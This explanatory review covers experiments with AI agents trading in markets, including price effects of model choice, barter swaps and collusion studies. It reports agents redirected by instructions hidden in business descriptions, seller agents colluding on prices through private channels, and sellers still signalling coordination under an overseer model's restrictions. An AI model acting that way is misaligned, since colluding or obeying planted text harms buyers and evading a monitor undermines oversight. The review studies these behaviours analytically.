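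Anthropic did not run a version of the market without conversation, so Project Deal can't show whether talking produced better prices than an order book would have. An order book would also suit this market poorly, since each item would need its own book with a single ask. A more useful control would keep the same listings but let agents reply only with numbers.

The participants were also unusual in that they were volunteers from an AI company, trading with colleagues and using money their employer had given them. One told Claude that he wanted his coworkers to see him as nice, not as a haggler. Anthropic describes the experiment as a pilot and notes that it did not make the market especially competitive. Strangers or firms might bargain harder and disclose less, and their agents might try to manipulate one another.

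### How much the stronger model gained

The comparison between Opus and Haiku is more reliable because models were randomly assigned to people in the mixed runs, so Anthropic could compare the same owner, with the same belongings and instructions, under both models. People completed about two more deals with Opus (2.07, p = 0.001). The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the model had no effect.

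Two more deals is a large difference when the average is a little over five. But Opus agents may have won deals that would otherwise have gone to Haiku agents, so a market in which everyone used Opus would not necessarily complete more deals. The real run, in which everyone had Opus, produced 186 of the 782 deals, slightly less than a quarter.

Anthropic estimated the effect on prices in two ways. The simpler method compares the 44 items that sold in both mixed runs, once through an Opus agent and once through a Haiku agent. The Opus agents sold them for $3.64 more on average (p = 0.011). The ruby appears to be one of these items. If so, its $30 gap makes up almost a fifth of the total difference, and the average gap for the other 43 items is about $3.

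The second method uses all 782 deals and accounts for both the buyer's and the seller's model. It compares prices for the same item across runs, so it relies on the 161 items that sold at least twice. On this estimate, an Opus seller received $2.68 more than a Haiku seller would have (p = 0.030), and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer (p = 0.015). Each gain is more than a fifth of the $12 median price, though judging by the ruby and the bike, expensive items may account for much of it.

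Both estimates are imprecise. The p-values imply 95 percent ranges of about 30 cents to $5 for the seller's gain and about 50 cents to $4.40 for the buyer's saving. The models were assigned at random, but the agents chose their own trading partners. Anthropic acknowledges that the estimates might overstate the effect if Opus agents were better at finding promising deals. An owner would benefit just as much from better searching as from better haggling, but haggling would then account for only part of the gain.

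An Opus seller raises the price by $2.68 and an Opus buyer lowers it by $2.45, so the same item should sell for only about 23 cents more between two Opus agents than between two Haiku agents. Using Opus, the stronger model, mostly moves surplus from one owner to the other, and an owner's price advantage largely disappears once everyone else uses it too.

Anthropic also reports that the average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent and $18.63 when it sold to another Opus agent. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 effect of the buyer's model in the estimate above. The two averages cover different items, so part of the gap may come from Haiku agents buying more expensive goods. Haiku buyers may also have done particularly badly against Opus sellers, which would not show up in an estimate that adds separate buyer and seller effects.

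### Aggressive instructions had little visible effect

Some participants asked for their agents to bargain aggressively. One wanted his to "negotiate hard and lowball at first" when buying. Anthropic had Claude identify these participants from the interview transcripts, then compared their results with everyone else's.

| Outcome | Opus instead of Haiku | Aggressive instructions instead of others |
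|---|---|---|
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points (p = 0.057) | +5.2 percentage points (p = 0.43) |
| Price received by the seller | +$2.68 (p = 0.030) | +$0.95 (p = 0.275), after allowing for asking prices |
| Price paid by the buyer | −$2.45 (p = 0.015) | +$0.56 (p = 0.778) |

Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effects, and aggressive buyers paid slightly more. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for this, the difference was only about $1.

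That adjustment is right if these sellers asked for more because they owned more valuable things. But if they asked for more because they bargain aggressively, it removes part of the bargaining effect being measured. A high opening price is itself an aggressive tactic, and the ruby sales suggest that opening prices can matter more than the haggling that follows.

The null results are also very uncertain. For aggressive buyers, the 95 percent range implied by the p-value runs from a saving of more than $3 to an extra cost of about $4.50, which includes an effect as large as the $2.45 that buyers saved by having Opus. The estimated effects of the model and the instructions on the chance of a sale are almost the same size, and neither is significant at the 5 percent level. Anthropic's claim that model quality mattered much more than the instructions is therefore better supported for prices than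 for sales.

Owners also chose their own instructions rather than receiving them at random, so those who asked for aggressive bargaining may have differed from the rest in what they sold or how badly they wanted to sell it. Anthropic notes some tension with work by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that people's prompting strategies do affect how their agents perform.

The agents did follow their instructions. The bike's buyer had asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and his agent used that voice in every published message, including a listing for a toy dog. It's much easier to see that an agent has adopted a style than to tell whether the style affects the price.

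### Why owners may have missed their losses

In the survey, 61 of the 69 participants ranked the results of all four runs, without being told which was real or which model had represented them, and 52 finished the whole survey. Twenty-eight people had been represented by Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. Seventeen of them preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 those of their Haiku run, a split that could easily be chance (p = 0.345).

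People were 0.2 points more satisfied with deals made by Opus than with deals made by Haiku on a seven-point scale, but the difference was not statistically significant. On another seven-point scale, where 4 meant that a deal was fair to both parties, Opus deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06.

The technology news site The Decoder reported the result under the headline *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, and added that the losers don't even notice. That is a reasonable summary of the averages, but the survey could easily have missed a modest effect. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer their Opus run for the result to be significant at the 5 percent level.

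The fairness scale has another weakness. Each end meant that the deal was unfair to a different party. If those parties were the buyer and the seller, scores for Haiku buyers who paid too much could offset scores for Haiku sellers who accepted too little, keeping the average near 4 even if participants had noticed both problems.

People could plausibly have missed the difference. Someone who made the average number of deals, half as buyer and half as seller, would have lost about $14 by having Haiku instead of Opus. Participants were comparing whole bundles of purchases and sales, and a person who got a snowboard in one run and a set of books in another might reasonably care more about that than about $14. Unless they compared the price of the same item across runs, they also couldn't see from a completed deal that a different agent could have got a better one.

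Most participants said they would take part again, and 46 percent said they would pay for such a service. This is evidence that the agents were useful to them, but it is little evidence of whether the prices were good.

### Swapping books without money

Anthropic's later *Project Swap* (2026) looked more closely at what agents know about their owners. Employees in six offices each brought a book they wanted to give away and had a five-minute chat with Claude about their reading tastes. Their agents then pitched the books, haggled and arranged swaps on an open trading floor. The aim was for everyone to go home with a book they would enjoy over the summer.

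Each participant also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared this ranking with the one their agent produced from the chat. The two rankings put 61 percent of pairs in the same order. A typical agent ordered about 27 of the 45 pairs correctly, compared with 22 or 23 for random guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat.

Errors like these can spoil a swap even if both agents bargain well. Suppose two agents exchange books because each predicts that its owner will prefer the new one, and each has a 61 percent chance of being right. If their errors are independent, both owners gain in 37 percent of swaps (0.61 × 0.61), both lose in 15 percent, and one gains while the other loses in 48 percent. The real results were probably better, because agents are likely to make most of their mistakes on books that their owners like about equally, where a mistake matters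 little, and because everyone had brought a book they were happy to lose.

Anthropic found that the agents traded well given what they knew, and that the market underperformed mainly because they lacked information about their owners. The same problem led an agent in Project Deal to buy its owner a duplicate snowboard.

Missing information and the lack of money can combine to make trade harder. Suppose Ana brings a thriller, Ben a history and Cara a cookbook. Ana would most like the history, Ben the cookbook and Cara the thriller. All three can get their first choice, but no single swap gives both parties what they want. Ana's agent could swap the thriller for Cara's cookbook, then swap the cookbook for Ben's history. Ana doesn't want the cookbook, so her agent would have reason to accept it only if it knew that Ben did, which it could learn by talking to the other agents.

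Now suppose Ana told Claude only that she enjoys cooking. Her agent gets the cookbook from Cara, treats it as the ideal book and stops trading. Cara is happy, but Ana has the wrong book and Ben still has the one he brought, even though neither Ana's agent nor Cara's made a bargaining mistake.

Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did. This supports the finding from Project Deal, where owners had picked their own instructions, so the effect of a tough style was hard to separate from the effect of the kind of person who asked for it. Anthropic chose the instructions in the reruns, although a different set might have had a larger effect.

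Project Swap had no order-book control either, and its participants were again employees of the company that makes the model. It also can't show how agents set money prices in chat, because it was a barter market. In Project Deal, an agent whose owner badly wanted the ruby could offer another $5. An agent swapping books can't add a small amount, so it has to offer a different book, find a third trader, or persuade the other agent that its owner would enjoy the book on offer.

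## What changes when some of the messages are private?

In Project Deal's public channel, rival buyers could read the ruby's listing and outbid one another. A private thread hides offers from everyone outside it. The effect on price depends on who is in the thread and how many threads each trader keeps open.

### Who learns which price

In the earlier example with six traders, the competitive price is between 6 and 7. If Buyer 10 and Seller 7 negotiate in a private thread and talk to no one else, they can settle anywhere between 7 and 10, and only they learn the price. Another pair may be trading the same good at 5.50. Prices should vary widely in such a market because each one depends only on two traders' limits and bargaining.

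Now suppose Buyer 10 opens private threads with all three sellers, who have no other customers. Each seller sees only its own thread, while the buyer sees all three quotes and can use the lowest to push the others down. Seller 7 drops out once the price falls below 7 and Seller 5 once it falls below 5, so Seller 3 makes the sale at about 5. The sellers can't check the rival quotes that Buyer 10 mentions. Economists call such claims cheap talk because they cost nothing to send and bind no one. But Buyer 10 can in fact buy from another seller, so the sellers still have to compete.

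If all six traders keep private threads open with everyone on the other side, and abandon any deal that a third trader would improve on, only prices between 6 and 7 can last. If the two best pairs trade at 5.50, Buyer 6 can offer either seller more, and if they trade at 7.50, Seller 7 can offer either buyer a lower price. Private threads can therefore lead to the same price as an order book, but they require one thread for each buyer-seller pair, which means nine for these six traders and 30,000 for 100 buyers and 300 sellers.

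A channel open only to sellers should raise prices. Suppose the three sellers agree there to ask for 7.50. The buyers see the asks but not the agreement. Buyer 10 and Buyer 8 still gain at that price, so two units sell. If Seller 3 and Seller 5 make the sales, their combined profit rises from 5 to 7. Smith's α is about 15 even though both trades happen at the same price, because it measures how far prices are from 6.50. The agreement is fragile, since Seller 7 has no customer and could win one by asking 7.40.

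### Many private threads in Magentic Marketplace

In the larger version of Magentic Marketplace, Bansal and colleagues simulated 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors. A restaurant customer wants one to three dishes and one or two amenities, such as live music or parking. Only customers can start a conversation. The directory returns only names and descriptions, so the customer's agent has to ask businesses for any other details it needs before it pays for an order proposal.

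The researchers score each purchase by the customer's utility:

utility = V × F − P

Here P is the price, and F is 1 if the order includes every item and amenity the customer needs and 0 otherwise. V is the value of having the need met, set at twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $20 on average, V is $40, and a customer who pays $16 for the right meal gains $24. A customer who pays $16 at a restaurant without the parking they need loses $16. A poor match therefore lowers the score far more than a poor price does, so the scores depend mostly on how well agents find suitable businesses and less on how well they haggle. The scores also leave out the businesses' costs, so they don't measure allocative efficiency.

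When the directory returned the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly reached the best possible total for customers. They beat a benchmark that picked at random among businesses meeting every requirement, so they must have used price to some extent. With a more realistic keyword search, the leading commercial models still beat a benchmark that bought from the cheapest business with the right menu and ignored amenities, so asking about amenities in private threads evidently helped.

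When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total utility fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 (on its minimal reasoning setting) and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses on a long list. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but contacting more businesses was not associated with better results.

One likely cause is that agents tend to accept the first offer they receive. In a test with three proposals, the models chose the first between 60 and 100 percent of the time and the third almost never. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of responding first at 10- to 30-fold, although for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market it was only 4.5-fold (60 percent against 13.3 percent). The order of the search results had much less effect on the leading models' choices.

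A customer who accepts the first offer loses nothing if the proposals are equally good, as with the identical businesses in the test of search order. But with 100 search results, early proposals are more likely to come from unsuitable businesses, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that this is why longer lists lowered utility.

Accepting the first offer also removes the main benefit of having several threads. If Buyer 10 pays whichever seller answers first, the other two quotes don't affect the price, and a seller who knows this will try to reply faster and keep its price high. A platform could hold proposals back until several have arrived, much as a call market collects orders before matching them.

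Businesses can also steer customers through their descriptions. Bansal and colleagues had some businesses add fake awards, invented reviews or warnings about competitors, and others insert text disguised as instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. With GPT-4o and two small open models, the fake instructions often redirected every payment to the business that planted them. If a customer's agent privately asks one business about its rivals' hygiene, the rivals aren't in the thread to contradict the answer.

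### Adding buyers and sellers in AgenticPay

Magentic Marketplace mainly tests shopping, while *AgenticPay* (Liu, Gu and Song, 2026) puts more weight on haggling. The full contracts described earlier come from another version of this benchmark. In the February 2026 version, the agents bargain only over price. Its 111 tasks range from one buyer and one seller to several of each, with goods worth between $350 and $120,000.

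Every message must contain an explicit price, and as in the later version, a program declares a deal once both sides have made the same proposal. An agent can therefore mention what others charge without accidentally committing to it. But the two proposals must match exactly, and weaker models often failed to resolve the last difference in price within the 20-round limit. Of the 54 negotiations that Llama 3.1 8B failed to complete, 25 came within 5 units of agreement. One-cent steps caused a similar stalemate in the order book.

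The benchmark's overall score for a valid deal in round t is

score = 0.99^(t−1) × (45 + 55 × 4 × r_b × r_s)

where r_b and r_s are the buyer's and the seller's shares of the surplus. The last part reaches its maximum of 55 when they split the surplus equally, and falls to zero when one side takes everything.

| Model | One buyer, one seller | One buyer, several sellers | Several buyers, one seller | Several of both |
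|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.4 | 85.7 | 88.5 | 89.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.5 | 80.0 | 83.9 | 87.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.1 | 82.6 | 80.9 | 84.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 63.2 | 50.1 | 64.7 | 77.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9 | 28.2 | 36.2 | 37.5 |

All five models scored higher with several buyers and sellers than with one of each. Liu and colleagues attribute this to liquidity. They say that agents have more chances to find a compatible partner and that the alternatives encourage reasonable offers.

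The three commercial models completed every negotiation, so their higher scores mainly mean that prices were closer to the midpoint of the bargaining range. The scores imply that Claude's typical distance from the midpoint fell from about 25 to 18 percent of the range, and GPT-5.2's from about 29 to 24 percent. This reduces one kind of dispersion, but the midpoint between two traders' limits is not the competitive price, and real competition would often push prices away from it.

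In these tasks, the buyers' own scores were lower with several sellers than with one for all five models, even though theory predicts that a buyer who can choose between sellers will get a larger share of the surplus. The drop was almost 12 points for Qwen3-14B and 0.6 to 2.6 points for the others. Claude's scores imply that the buyer's share fell from about 37 to 32 percent. Liu and colleagues ran each task only once, so the smaller declines may be due to chance, but no model showed the predicted gain. Like the agents that accepted the first proposal in Magentic Marketplace, these buyers seem to have made little use of their alternatives.

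Running the threads at the same time didn't help buyers run by commercial models either. They scored 0.7 to 1.7 points lower than when negotiations ran one after another, while sellers scored higher. The reported rates are consistent with only 12 tasks per mode, and the averages combine cases where the buyer had several threads with cases where the seller did.

In the later version of the benchmark, results were worse in markets with more traders. Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall score was 47.3 with one buyer and one seller and 40.6 in larger markets, and the joint gain fell from 58 to 52 percent of the maximum. Agents in that version negotiate other terms as well as price, and they can address only one partner per turn, so they can't press several rivals at once. The models and goods also differ from those in the earlier version. Adding traders to a chat market therefore doesn't always lead to better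 deals, even when the agents can reach them all.

### When only the sellers can talk

Agrawal and colleagues gave the five sellers in their double auction a private channel. Buyers and sellers could all see the queues of bids and asks, so prices remained public. Once in each of the 30 rounds, a seller could send a message to the other four, who received it before the next round. The instructions did not suggest using the channel to fix prices. The researchers ran ten sessions with the channel and ten without it, using GPT-4.1 for every agent.

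With messages, sellers' average asks stayed above the $90 midpoint throughout and became more alike over time, whereas without messages they did not stay above it after the first ten rounds. The effect on trade prices was less clear. They averaged $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, but the 95 percent ranges overlap, and by a rough calculation the difference is not quite significant at the 5 percent level.

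The researchers then kept the channel open and varied the pressure on the sellers. In some sessions, each seller's instructions included a message from the company's chief executive, saying that management was tracking the average price of the agent's trades and would decommission the agent if it did not maintain healthy margins. In others, an overseer model read the sellers' messages. The exchange warned sellers that they would lose their licence if they colluded, and if the overseer gave the highest score for collusion, all later messages could be at most five characters long.

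| Condition | Average trade price (95% range) | Total seller profit | Approximate number of trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 (86.18–89.69) | $613 | 80 |
| Messages | $90.52 (88.06–92.87) | $451 | 43 |
| Messages and overseer | $86.24 (85.15–87.30) | $365 | 58 |
| Messages and pressure | $96.26 (95.84–96.60) | $378 | 23 |
| Messages, pressure and overseer | $96.16 (95.65–96.55) | $450 | 28 |

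The last column repeats the earlier rough estimate, profit divided by margin, for each condition. With 150 equally valuable trades possible, the market realised about 53 percent of the surplus without messages and 29 percent with them. If the sellers formed a cartel, it seems to have lowered their profits, although the profit ranges with and without messages overlap widely. They asked for more per lot but sold far fewer lots. Buyers lost more than sellers because they paid higher prices and missed many profitable trades.

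Pressure from the chief executive's message affected price much more than the channel did, raising the average trade price by almost $6. The overseer's presence lowered the price by about $4 without that message, but made no visible difference with it. Sellers who had lost their longer messages sometimes kept trying to coordinate. Some sent a down arrow, and one wrote "wait".

The choice of model had a smaller effect. In a separate set of sessions, trades averaged $91.44 when all sellers ran on GPT-4.1 and $88.63 when all ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with overlapping ranges. Claude sellers were more willing to lower their asks to secure a trade. Mixed groups of three GPT-4.1 sellers and two Claude sellers traded at an average of $89.37 and earned the highest average profit, $638.

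### High prices without a cartel

Sellers can charge more than the competitive price without colluding. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) recounts a distinction between genuine collusion, in which sellers keep prices high by rewarding cooperation and punishing undercutting, and spurious collusion, in which they fail to discover that undercutting would be profitable. Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, adds the case in which a single seller raises prices by behaving non-competitively while its rival competes normally.

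Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, test for punishment directly. They copy a running market, force one seller in the copy to cut its price for one period, and compare the rival's next moves with those in the original. If both sellers charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63, a rival that matches the cut will also charge 1.63 in the next period, but a cartel needs a response strong enough to make cheating unprofitable.

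High prices alone don't show whether agents would punish a rival for undercutting them, as two small trained models illustrate. One had trained against a rival that copied its last price, and the other against a rival that kept undercutting it. When each played against its own copy, both earned about 96 percent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would bring. After a forced price cut, copies of the first model did not respond, while copies of the second matched the cut in full. Only the second pair could enforce its high prices, and its training method produced models that could do so in only four of nine runs. Tran and Yu tested nine language models using prompts alone, and one punished undercutting in the pricing game.

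Buyers pay the same high price whether sellers agreed on it or their agents misread the market. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites the argument that the harm to consumers comes from the prices and not from the strategies behind them, and uses "algorithmic collusion" to mean any price above the competitive level. But the remedy depends on the cause. Closing a private channel may break up an agreement between sellers, but it won't stop agents that overcharge by mistake.

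Comparing sessions with and without messages in Agrawal and colleagues' experiment largely answers the objection. Both conditions used the same model, limits, instructions about profit and method of generating opening quotes. If GPT-4.1 sellers ask too much because they are patient or misunderstand the auction, they should do so in both conditions, so the difference in asks must come from something about the channel.

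Sellers could still have asked for more for some reason other than an agreement. Agrawal and colleagues expected capable models to take the presence of the private channel alone as a nudge to collude. A control in which sellers could discuss only neutral matters would separate this nudge from the effect of what they tell each other. The experiment also doesn't show whether sellers would have punished a cheat, because nobody forced a seller to undercut the others. It is good evidence that messages led sellers to ask for more, but weaker evidence that they enforced a cartel.

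Comparing asks with $90 does not answer the objection, because $90 is only the middle of the competitive range. A seller who asks for more may just be bargaining for a larger share of the surplus.

The pressure comparison has a similar weakness. The chief executive threatens sellers over the average price of their trades, so each has a reason to hold out for a higher price even if it ignores the other four. Agrawal and colleagues concede that this could explain the high asks without collusion. Sellers could send messages both with and without the pressure, so a cleaner test would also apply the pressure to sellers who can't communicate.

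Some sellers in these sessions explicitly tried to coordinate. In the first round of one session, a seller under pressure wrote to the others, "Let's hold firm on higher asks for now". In another, a seller planned to keep its ask at $96.77 to support "coalition stability". These texts don't show how much of the $6 increase came from coordination.

The overseer comparison falls in between. Prices fell when sellers lost most of their ability to talk, as one would expect if messages had been keeping prices up. But the sellers were also threatened with losing their licences, which might have made them price more cautiously regardless of what their messages had achieved.

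The model that scored the sellers' written reasoning for coordination gave very similar scores when it judged the same rounds ten times. But consistent scores can still be wrong about what drives the prices, because agents don't always act on what they write. Tran and Yu found that most agents that wrote about price wars never waged one.

### A private back-channel and a public price board

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a related experiment from that August. Three to eight agents sold goods in a Bertrand game, in which sellers compete by setting prices. Each had a wholesale cost of 10 and the goal of maximising its own profit. When the agents could message each other privately, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent warned the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to divide up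 the market. By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

The sellers stated the terms of an agreement, which is more direct evidence of one than a high price would be. Their statements don't show whether they would have punished a seller that broke it.

The agents also matched one another's prices to the penny when they had no direct channel and could see only a public board of listings. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but competition can also produce identical prices. In the simplest Bertrand game, competing sellers of identical goods with the same cost all end up charging that cost or just above it. Anthropic doesn't give the prices in this condition, so the matching could reflect either tacit collusion or a price war.

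It could also reflect the agents' similarity. Anthropic notes elsewhere in the study that copies of a model often make the same choice independently. In a software project, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) shows that simple learning algorithms that optimise separately can settle on the same high price if they happen to try the same prices at the same time. Each then learns how well a high price pays when its rival also charges it, but learns little about undercutting. It is not known whether copies of a language model fall into this pattern, but they seem more likely to than sellers that run on different software.

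Some language-model sellers seem to avoid price wars deliberately without exchanging messages. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two agents told to value future profits settled on prices about 22 percent above the competitive level and gave avoiding price wars as a reason. When one of the two valued only immediate profit, the gap was about 10 percent. With three sellers that valued future profits, it was 36 percent, though prices took longer to reach that level, and with four it was 11 percent. Closing a private channel may therefore leave prices above the competitive level, especially when there are few sellers and they can see one another's prices.

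## Do the same traders do better with an order book or with bargaining?

The results from Struski and colleagues' order book and Project Deal's chat don't show which kind of market works better, because the models, goods and limits all differed. GPT-5.4 left almost half the surplus unrealised in the order book, while Claude closed hundreds of deals in the chat. A fair comparison gives the same traders the same limits and changes only the rules. Economists have made such comparisons with people for decades, and a few researchers have begun to make them with language models.

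### People who trade in pairs

In the classroom markets Chamberlin described in 1948, students with private price limits walked around and haggled with whoever they met. Bergstrom reports that the number of trades exceeded the equilibrium number in 42 of 46 such markets and equalled it in the other four. Chamberlin attributed the extra trades to prices varying between conversations. Sellers whose costs are above the equilibrium price can trade if they negotiate a high enough price, and buyers who value the good at less than the equilibrium price can trade if they negotiate a low enough one.

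Bergstrom gives an example in which 16 sellers have a cost of $10 and 8 have a cost of $30, while 16 buyers value the good at $20 and 8 value it at $40. In equilibrium, the low-cost sellers sell 16 units at $20, for a total surplus of $320. If everyone is instead paired at random and each pair trades when both can gain, every low-cost seller trades, and so does any high-cost seller who meets a $40 buyer. The most likely number of such meetings is three, which makes 19 trades. Each of the three extra trades lowers the total surplus by $10, leaving $290, or 91 percent of the equilibrium surplus.

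Haggling in pairs therefore wastes little in this example, provided that everyone who can trade does. Chamberlin's results met this condition because he added the missing trades himself. In four or five of his markets, he found a buyer and a seller who could still have profited from a deal. He recorded a deal between them at the midpoint of their limits, reasoning that they would have found each other with more time. When Bergstrom and Eugene Kwok ran similar markets in 31 classrooms, a few ended with fewer trades than in equilibrium.

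Smith's 1962 markets came much closer to the competitive price than Chamberlin's. Bergstrom and Kwok, in *Extracting Valuable Data from Classroom Trading Pits*, attribute the difference to a design that gave traders more information about prices. But Smith's students also traded for several rounds, while Chamberlin's traded for only one, so the comparison doesn't show how much the public quotes contributed.

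Attanasi, Centorrino and Manzoni (2020, *Zero-Intelligence vs. Human Agents*) made a cleaner comparison with 6,400 students at computers. In half the 300 sessions, everyone saw the best bid and the best ask, and each new quote had to improve on them, as in an order book. In the other half, a student could send a price to only one person at a time, and nobody else saw it. Students in both markets saw the prices of completed trades, had the same one or two minutes per round, and could not send text.

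| Traders in the market | Rounds with too few trades, public quotes | Rounds with too few trades, private offers | Average price minus equilibrium price, public quotes | Average price minus equilibrium price, private offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33.7% | 56.4% | +1.71 | −0.44 |
| 20 | 29.4% | 48.3% | +0.14 | −1.59 |
| 40 | 20.0% | 57.2% | +0.42 | −2.55 |
| 80 | 13.3% | 86.7% | −0.03 | −3.31 |

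The equilibrium price was 64 in every market. With 10 traders, private offers gave the more accurate average price, but as markets grew, the average moved closer to 64 with public quotes and further away with private offers. The shortage of trades followed the same pattern. Part of that trend may come from the measure, which counts 31 trades out of a possible 32 as a shortage, but the gap in allocative efficiency also widened with market size. An earlier study, *Over-the-counter markets vs. double auctions* (Attanasi, Centorrino and Moscati, 2016), found that with 40 traders, efficiency was almost 8 percentage points lower under private bargaining.

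Waiting could explain why market size has opposite effects with public and private offers. A rival may take a good public offer within a second, and this is more likely when there are more rivals. A private offer goes to one person, who can let it stand and hope for a better one, which is more likely when there are more traders on the other side. Programs that bid at random, and so never hold out, traded too little in at most 7 percent of rounds with private offers. But they also had up to 32 minutes per round, so their lack of strategy isn't the only reason they did better.

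### Phone calls and electronic auctions for bonds

Outside the classroom, investors can trade the same corporate bond by phone or electronically. *Click or Call?* (Hendershott and Madhavan, 2012) analysed 1.8 million trades in US investment-grade bonds from January 2010 to April 2011. By phone, an investor negotiates with one dealer at a time. On the electronic platform MarketAxess, the investor sends one request to many dealers, each dealer submits a price before a deadline, and the investor picks the best. This is a sealed auction rather than an order book, because the dealers post no standing quotes and do not see one another's prices.

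One measure of trading cost is half the difference between the average price investors paid for a bond on a given day and the average price they received for it. For trades between $100,000 and $1 million, this cost was 0.085 percent on MarketAxess and 0.324 percent elsewhere, or about $430 and $1,620 on a $500,000 trade.

The advantage shrank as trades got larger. After adjusting for the bonds' age, maturity, issue size and other differences, Hendershott and Madhavan found no significant difference for trades of $5 million or more. Investors made less than 4 percent of these trades on MarketAxess, compared with 26 percent of trades between $100,000 and $1 million.

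An investor with a large block to sell has a good reason to phone one dealer rather than send a request to 25. The request would reveal to all 25 that a big seller is in the market, and some may sell first and push the price down. Phoning one dealer limits this leak but gives that dealer more bargaining power. Competition was valuable in the auctions, where costs were 0.20 to 0.35 percent when only a few dealers replied and about zero when more than ten did.

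Investors chose how to trade each bond, and they tended to send the easier trades to MarketAxess. Customers who traded only occasionally may also have been unwilling to pay to connect to the platform, in which case the phone prices partly reflect differences between customers. Hendershott and Madhavan adjust for these choices statistically, but they note that only an experiment that randomly assigned orders to venues could fully capture the difference. They also had no record of failed phone negotiations, while about 30 percent of the electronic auctions ended without a trade.

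### The same language models under five sets of rules

With language models, a researcher can assign the rules at random and observe every failure. Chupilkin set up a market with four buyers, who value a unit at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers, whose costs are 30, 45, 65 and 85. In equilibrium, all but the last buyer and the last seller trade, at a price between 65 and 70, for a total surplus of 120. Agents know their own limit and the history of earlier rounds. Two of the five sets of rules are already familiar: the call market, and the continuous double auction in which each agent has one turn per round. The other three are:

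- **Posted offers:** each seller posts one ask, and the buyers simultaneously choose one or pass.
- **Posted bids:** each buyer posts one bid, and the sellers simultaneously choose one or pass.
- **Bilateral bargaining:** the software pairs buyers and sellers at random, each names one price, and they trade if the bid is at least as high as the ask.

Chupilkin ran ten markets of five rounds each for every combination of rules and model family, for 1,000 rounds in total. The table averages over the four families (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash).

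| Rules | Allocative efficiency | Trades per round (equilibrium: 3) | Prices compared with the 65–70 band | Buyers' share of surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 88.6% | 2.55 | second closest | less than half |
| Continuous double auction | 71.5% | 2.42 | third closest | less than half |
| Posted offers | 66.5% | 1.52 | far below | 83.7% |
| Posted bids | 66.2% | 1.41 | far above | 14.3% |
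| Bilateral bargaining | 56.4% | 1.91 | closest | about half |

Bilateral bargaining had the lowest efficiency, but it allowed no messages, counteroffers or choice of partner, so it was not a conversation. If the buyer with a limit of 70 bids 55 and the seller with a cost of 45 asks for 60, their round ends without a trade, even though both would gain at any price from 46 to 69. Two agents in a chat would probably have agreed on a price around 57.

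We can use the agents' limits to estimate how much surplus was lost to random pairing. If every agent named its true limit, 13 of the 16 possible pairs could trade, and their surpluses add up to 405. Each pair forms with a probability of one in four, so an average round would have 3.25 trades and a surplus of about 101, or 84 percent of the maximum. Random pairing therefore accounts for about 16 of the 44 percentage points that the market lost. The other 28 points come from pairs that could have traded but named prices that didn't meet. Some of these pairs might have reached a deal if they could have kept talking.

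Bilateral bargaining also produced the prices closest to equilibrium, even though it wasted the most surplus. The price measure ignores trades that don't happen, and the choice of limits may have helped. If all 13 profitable pairs split the difference, their average price would be 66.7, inside the competitive band. The four pairs with the most to gain, probably the most likely to agree, would all trade at prices within 5 of the band. So agents could come close to the competitive price by splitting the difference, without learning anything about the rest of the market.

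In the posted-price markets, the side that set the prices got the worse deal. Chupilkin suggests that agents post attractive prices to make sure someone accepts. How agents choose partners could also explain this. If all four buyers pick the cheapest ask, only one of them gets it, so the round has few trades and the recorded price is low even if the other sellers asked for much more. The trades that did occur had an average surplus of more than 50, compared with 40 in equilibrium, which is why these markets beat bilateral bargaining despite completing fewer trades.

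Agents also had only one turn each in the continuous double auction, so Chupilkin's result compares a very short order-book session with a very short negotiation.

It also depends heavily on the model.

| Rules | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 92.3% | 98.2% | 63.8% | 100.0% |
| Continuous double auction | 80.4% | 89.1% | 81.4% | 35.2% |
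| Posted offers | 68.2% | 74.8% | 54.8% | 68.2% |
| Posted bids | 68.0% | 85.8% | 51.1% | 59.8% |
| Bilateral bargaining | 54.4% | 57.1% | 33.2% | 81.0% |

GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude realised 26 to 48 percentage points more surplus in the continuous double auction than in bilateral bargaining, while Gemini realised 46 points less. Averaged across the four models, the auction's advantage was 15 points, but it would be 35 points without Gemini.

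Gemini's 81 percent in bilateral bargaining is close to the 84 percent that random pairing allows, so its agents must have named prices generous enough to close nearly every valuable deal. Claude's agents seem to have held out for better prices. That would hurt them in bilateral bargaining and the call market, where both sides name a price without seeing the other's, but less in the continuous double auction, where an agent can see an offer and accept it. Chupilkin doesn't isolate why Gemini did so badly in the continuous double auction.

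All these results come from one set of limits, with ten markets for each combination of model and rules. The ranking of the rules might change if, for example, there were many more buyers than sellers.

### Agents that can talk and choose a partner

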